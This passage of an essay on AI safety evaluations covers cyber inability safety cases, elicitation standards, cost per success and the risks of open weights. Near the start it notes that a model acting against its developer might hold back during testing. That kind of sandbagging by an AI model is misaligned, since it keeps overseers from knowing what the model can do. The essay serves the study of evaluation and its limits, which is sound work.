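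Only the first proposal ties the word "reasonable" to actual danger. The second and third help an evaluator judge whether that standard has been met, and the margin allows for whatever the evaluator has missed. A workable definition of a reasonable agent would be one that the people in the threat model, taken together, could build before the next evaluation with their money, skill, access and public knowledge, without already having the answer to the task.

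That definition covers human misuse. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart explain that it doesn't work for a model acting against its developer's wishes, because a human attacker's skill doesn't limit which abilities the model uses. Such a model might use abilities that no evaluator, criminal or government had brought out, and it might hold back during the test.

### The cyber inability safety case

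A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The nuclear, aviation and rail industries already use them. Goemans and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI, wrote a template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to cause unacceptable harm through cyberattacks, even without safeguards.

The argument breaks that claim down by first separating new kinds of attack from known ones, then dividing the known ones into combinations of attacker, method and target. The developer tests at least the easiest combinations, assuming that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

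In the main example, a data analyst or engineer who knows little about security uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure, such as an energy supplier's network. The developer has to show that the model can't raise this person to the level of a security professional with one to three years' experience. The evidence comes from two sets of capture-the-flag tasks, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. The score that counts as reaching the higher level comes from experiments with people of different skill levels or from expert estimates.

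A low score supports the argument only if the evaluators brought out enough of the model's ability. The template requires as much elicitation as the attacker in the example could manage, so a case about novice attackers requires less elicitation than one about state attackers. Independent reviewers should see the transcripts and a record of the elicitation. Evaluators should also watch public leaderboards for new techniques.

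Goemans and colleagues list reasons why the argument could fail, which they call defeaters. Some attackers will keep their best techniques secret. A state may also have a private collection of software flaws that would make better training data than the evaluator's. They suggest low thresholds for both problems, but the template doesn't specify how low. A developer using the template would also have to decide how many attempts per task the score should allow, and one would be far too few for an attacker with $1,000.

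The assumption that a model will fail at hard attacks if it fails at easy ones has become more doubtful. Models don't always find the same things difficult as people do, and one that is poor at basic deception might still find flaws that experts have missed for decades. A developer would do better to test several kinds of attack than to infer safety from failure at the easiest one.

The conclusion also depends on every supporting claim being true. Suppose a developer is 95% confident of each of five independent claims: that it considered the right attacks, chose suitable tasks, set suitable thresholds, brought out enough of the model's ability and ran the tests correctly. It should then be about 77% confident that all five are true. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest adding probabilities in future work.

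An inability argument no longer holds once a model has shown the ability. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a working exploit by morning. After such a result, a developer has to either argue that its safeguards prevent misuse or limit who can use the model.

### Would this standard hold back useful models?

Critics can fairly object that a single rare success would mark almost any capable model as dangerous, and that people would lose the benefits of models that were safe enough to release. How much this matters depends largely on what the developer does after a success. With Mythos Preview, success led to a restricted release in which companies used the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. A developer can also add safeguards, or decide that the benefits justify the risk. The standard determines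 whether the developer can rely on the model being unable to succeed, which is only part of the safety decision.

Barnett and Thiergart would go further and have regulators stop development of high-risk systems unless the assumptions behind the evaluations, including adequate elicitation, are very probably true. They also believe developers can't currently justify many of those assumptions, so this rule could stop a great deal of work. The objection about delay is much stronger against this rule than against the narrower standard.

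Under this standard, evaluators could also blame a new model for dangers that already existed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* suggests that earlier models might have found many of the flaws attributed to Mythos Preview, and that discoveries may have increased because spending rose sharply. Anthropic's programme for partners included up to $100 million in credits for using its models. Evaluators can address this problem by giving an older model the same tools and budget for comparison.

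Anthropic made a comparison of this kind when it tested whether its models could turn flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. More spending probably doesn't explain a difference that large. But the experiment tested exploiting flaws, not finding them, so Epoch AI could still be right about finding flaws.

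### Do lucky successes and high costs matter?

The same experiment is relevant to the objection that the standard rewards luck. Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as having a near-0% success rate at developing exploits on its own. If it made 400 attempts at $20 each, its two successes cost an average of $4,000. That is more than a novice with $1,000 could spend, but an organised criminal group could easily afford it. Firefox's developers had already fixed these flaws in the next version, so such an exploit would have worked only against people who hadn't updated.

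An attacker doesn't care whether a genuine success was lucky, because the stolen data is the same either way. The objection does apply to successes that depend on the test itself, such as guessing a short flag, since those wouldn't happen in a real attack.

Very rare successes may still be irrelevant because they cost too much. At $10 an attempt, a success rate of one in a million means each success costs $10 million on average, which a well-resourced state could afford but a novice could not.

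Another objection is that asking whether an agent can succeed ignores cost and reliability, which is true if an evaluator reports only pass@k. A more useful report would also give the cost and duration of an attempt, the cost per success and the likely consequences of a failure. It should compare the result with what an attacker could do without the model. An agent that completes a break-in for $200 makes the attack much more affordable if the alternative is a freelance hacker who charges $2,000, but it adds little if a stolen password for the target is on sale for $20.

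High running costs for ordinary users offer less protection than they might seem to. Tenable estimates that using Mythos Preview as a continuous scanner could cost up to $500,000 a year per employee, too much for most companies. But an attacker can stop paying after finding one usable flaw, while a defender has to keep checking all its software.

Testing also costs money, and METR's *Autonomy evals guide* presents its elicitation procedure as a reasonable attempt to balance safety and cost. A developer can save money by starting with easier tasks. If a model fails even those by a wide margin after good elicitation, months of work on the harder ones would probably add little.

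### Tools that nobody has built yet

The hardest objection to answer is that evaluators can't test future scaffolds, training methods or tools. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* notes that a model might later become more capable without itself changing, by using newer models as tools. Redwood Research accepts that no team can stand in for the entire machine learning research community over the coming years.

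A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can retest it as tools improve, so each evaluation needs to cover only the period until the next one. This works only if the developer acts quickly and is willing to withdraw a product that earns money. Goemans and colleagues count the incentive not to withdraw it as another defeater.

A developer that releases a model's weights can't recall the copies, so it has to decide once. Goemans and colleagues therefore say that a safety case for an open model needs more foresight about how people might misuse it. Before publishing the model, the developer should train it on the dangerous task, use a larger safety margin, and consider attackers who will have better tools than any available today. These steps still don't establish a firm upper limit on what the model could do.

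A future model powerful enough to make an old open model dangerous might be able to do the dangerous work itself. An attacker would then gain little from the old model, unless the newer one refuses harmful requests. In that case, the attacker could use the newer model for steps that look innocent and the old model for the rest, since an open model has no owner to enforce its refusals.

Another reply is that better open models will probably appear anyway. Crosley reports that one open-weight model had completed The Last Ones by 23 July 2026, less than four months after the first closed model did. If an equally capable model is already public, withholding a new one prevents little harm. But this argument can't justify publishing the first open model to reach a dangerous level, which is also the model for which the developer has the least evidence about what other people's agents will be able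 to do.
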